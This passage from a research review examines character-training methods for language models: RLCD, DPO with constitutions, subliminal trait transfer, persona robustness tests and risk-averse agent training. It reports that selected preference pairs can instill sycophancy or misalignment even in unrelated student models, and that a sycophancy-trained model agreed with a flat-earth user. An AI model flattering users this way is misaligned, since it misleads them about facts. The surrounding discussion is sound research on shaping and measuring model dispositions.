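RLCD was compared with context distillation, which imitates only the answers to the good prompt. With data from a 7-billion-parameter model, human raters scored the two methods almost equally on harmlessness, at 4.51 and 4.49 (each pair of scores adds up to nine). On separate prompts that tested helpfulness, RLCD led by 5.73 to 3.27. GPT-4 preferred RLCD on both measures. The bad answers seem to have helped, but some of the difference may come from RLCD's use of reinforcement learning, since context distillation uses supervised fine-tuning.

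Labels can still be wrong when both answers come from the same source. The preference model trained on the 7B model's harmlessness pairs agreed with human judgments 52.4% of the time, which is close to chance, and data from a 30B model raised this only to 55.9%. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that a better prompt doesn't guarantee a better answer, so it also has the model score both answers.

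But relabelling the pairs helps only if the model judging them is good enough. When Yang and colleagues had the 7B model relabel its own pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30B model as the judge, this fell to 54.6%, and relabelling gave better results for story outlines.

Even within one model, a prompt can change more than the intended trait. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) removes one such side effect, a change in answer length, by resampling its rewritten answers to match the model's usual lengths on the same questions.

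Developers can also reduce, without eliminating, the differences between chosen and rejected answers that come from who wrote them. In *Thomson* (2026), experts edit a model's answers to fit a "Public AI Constitution", and the original answers become the rejected ones. Where a small correction is enough, most of the text stays in the model's own words. The synthetic pairs control these differences less tightly, because three other models rewrite the answers and can add their own style.

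One can also keep a separate teacher but use only its trait term. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to select pairs from an existing preference dataset. A pair scores highly if a system prompt, such as an instruction to be sycophantic, raises the teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. This score is the difference between the two answers' trait terms, even though neither answer was written under the prompt.

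*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms, in experiments on sycophancy and misalignment, that DPO on the selected pairs strengthens the trait more than DPO on randomly selected pairs. The effect also occurs in students unrelated to the teacher. So the trait term can teach a disposition, including an undesirable one, even when a teacher's style doesn't distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

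### What the trained models prefer

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their students had acquired a character by measuring revealed preferences instead of asking the models to describe themselves. A system prompt gives the model two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait it adopted. Maiya and colleagues used 25,000 such answers to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess rankings.

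Training made the trait scores more spread out, which means the models' preferences became stronger. It also made the models more alike. The average rank correlation between the three students' trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

This convergence could come from the constitution or from the teacher, GLM. All three students learned to prefer GLM's answers to their own, so they would probably have grown more alike even if GLM had received no constitution. The introspection stage is another possible cause, since each student wrote its transcripts with the same constitution in its prompt. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GLM's interpretation of "gentle" affects both the chosen answers it writes and the scores it gives as the judge.

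Two additional DPO runs would separate the teacher's influence from the constitution's. One would use GLM's in-character answers as the chosen examples and its ordinary answers as the rejected ones, which leaves only the trait term. The other would use GLM's ordinary answers as chosen and the student's as rejected, which leaves only the source term. If the source-only run also brought the correlation close to 0.87, that figure would be weak evidence about the constitution's effect. No one seems to have published either run for character training, or any other ablation of its rejected answers. Chen and colleagues varied the rejected answers in SODA, but without a constitution.

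Differences between personas are better evidence, because only the constitution changes while the teacher, the student and the source of the rejected answers stay the same. The loving and flourishing constitutions made traits such as arrogance less preferred, and the misaligned constitution largely reversed the pattern. The loving and misaligned models thus differed, although they should have come out much the same under the distance reading. This comparison is close to the test of that reading proposed at the start.

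Training also reduced the models' preference for traits opposed to those in their constitutions, even though the constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its letter. They may be right, but the test is close to the training data. "Calm", "patient" and "supportive" are among the test's 144 traits and also appear in the loving constitution. A model that had only lost the ability to be blunt would also appear to prefer gentleness. One version of the test tells the model to pick a trait at random, and a strong preference there would suggest a fixed manner more than a choice.

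Scores on TruthfulQA make a similar comparison possible for honesty. These are percentages for the finished models.

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 47.9 | 44.5 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

The flourishing models scored 9 to 12 points higher than the misaligned ones, so the constitution affected truthfulness. But a constitution that commits the model to honesty didn't make Llama or Qwen more truthful than they were before training. Qwen lost about 7 points with both the flourishing and the loving constitution, which suggests a shared cause, such as the teacher or the training itself. Comparing the flourishing models only with the original ones would mix the constitution's effect with that of any shared cause.

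The blog replication found signs that manner changes more easily than factual honesty, at least in a larger model. After training on the sycophantic persona, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with a user who believed the Earth is flat. Llama 3.3 70B praised the user's curiosity but maintained that the Earth is round. Its trait ranking also stayed closer to the original, with a correlation of 0.70, versus 0.42 for the 8B model. The replication used only 2,000 comparisons per model.

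### How far the character holds

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether users' instructions could make the models drop their personas. They trained a classifier to identify which of the eleven personas produced an answer, then added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 new prompts. The classifier can't tell the personas apart by stylistic habits they all picked up from GLM, their shared teacher.

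On average, the trained models stayed in character better than models given a system prompt or models under activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. The full pipeline did better than DPO alone.

A second test shows how much DPO achieved without introspection. The original model answers a question as it usually would, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification and about 0.09 for guessing.

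| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone clearly taught the students distinct characters, which persisted when the students were reminded of their old manner. We can't tell how much of this came from the contrast with the default answers, because DPO wasn't compared with training the students only to imitate GLM's answers.

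Introspection also improved quality. GLM, again the judge, rated the finished models more coherent than the DPO-only models in 75% to 88% of comparisons. In one example, the original Llama was asked for a haiku and wrote about snow. After DPO for the humorous persona, it still wrote about snow. It changed the subject only after introspection, when it compared its thoughts to popcorn. Maiya and colleagues noticed that the original model nearly always wrote about subjects like snow, so in this case DPO did not remove the habit, even though the rejected answers were full of the model's habits.

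The characters were much weaker outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong post, tested the released models on ten of the personas. In chat, the finished models' F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.94, close to the original results. When the same models worked as agents, using tools to complete a task and then sending an email, their emails scored only 0.29 to 0.55. The models with only the DPO stage scored 0.18 to 0.26.

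Some of the drop may come from the test. The classifier was trained on chat answers, and a model might reasonably leave jokes out of a business email. A commenter on the post suggested having the models write emails in ordinary chat, which would separate the effect of the email format from the effect of the agent setting. Even so, a character that depends this much on format fits poorly with the idea that the models learned values that apply in new situations.

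### Testing choices instead of manner

Some newer pipelines don't use pairs of answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) teaches a constitution through synthetic documents, then fine-tuning on answers written with the constitution in the prompt, and finally reinforcement learning with a model as judge. Another LessWrong post, *A list of research directions in character training*, proposes replacing the DPO stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and is trained to match a teacher's probabilities on them. The post leaves open whether the teacher should be a stronger model or the student itself.

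Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the student itself. They wanted agents that would take a sure \$40 over a coin flip for \$100 but would still prefer a 75% chance of \$600 to a sure \$5. A frozen copy of each model, with a constitution describing this attitude in its prompt, served as the teacher. The student minimised its KL divergence from the teacher on its own answers, and that divergence splits in a familiar way:

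$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c)\big) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original model without the constitution, so minimising the left side means maximising the trait term with a KL penalty of strength one. There is no source term, and the best student matches the prompted model exactly. If DPO were run with $\beta=0.1$ on pairs from the same two prompts, the target would be a character ten times as pronounced.

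The model has to make decisions in these tests, so they come closer to measuring a value than a persona classifier does. The training prompts excluded choices between two options with stated probabilities, which is the format of the main benchmark. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained other copies of the model directly on benchmark questions, including one set trained with DPO on 600 pairs.

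They then changed the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained students made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on the benchmark. Without a menu, the benchmark-trained models, including the DPO models, often reused the answer template from their training and put the whole budget on the gamble.

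The advantage didn't extend to the two Gemma models, where benchmark training did as well or better. The Qwen figures also come from the best of twelve constitutions, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Since the DPO models trained on different data, the comparison is better evidence about broad character descriptions than about whether rejected answers help.

Even without a source term, the students learned more than Dhoot and colleagues intended. The larger Gemma student was too cautious every time a question called for taking a favourable gamble. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more strongly, the largest consistent side effect.
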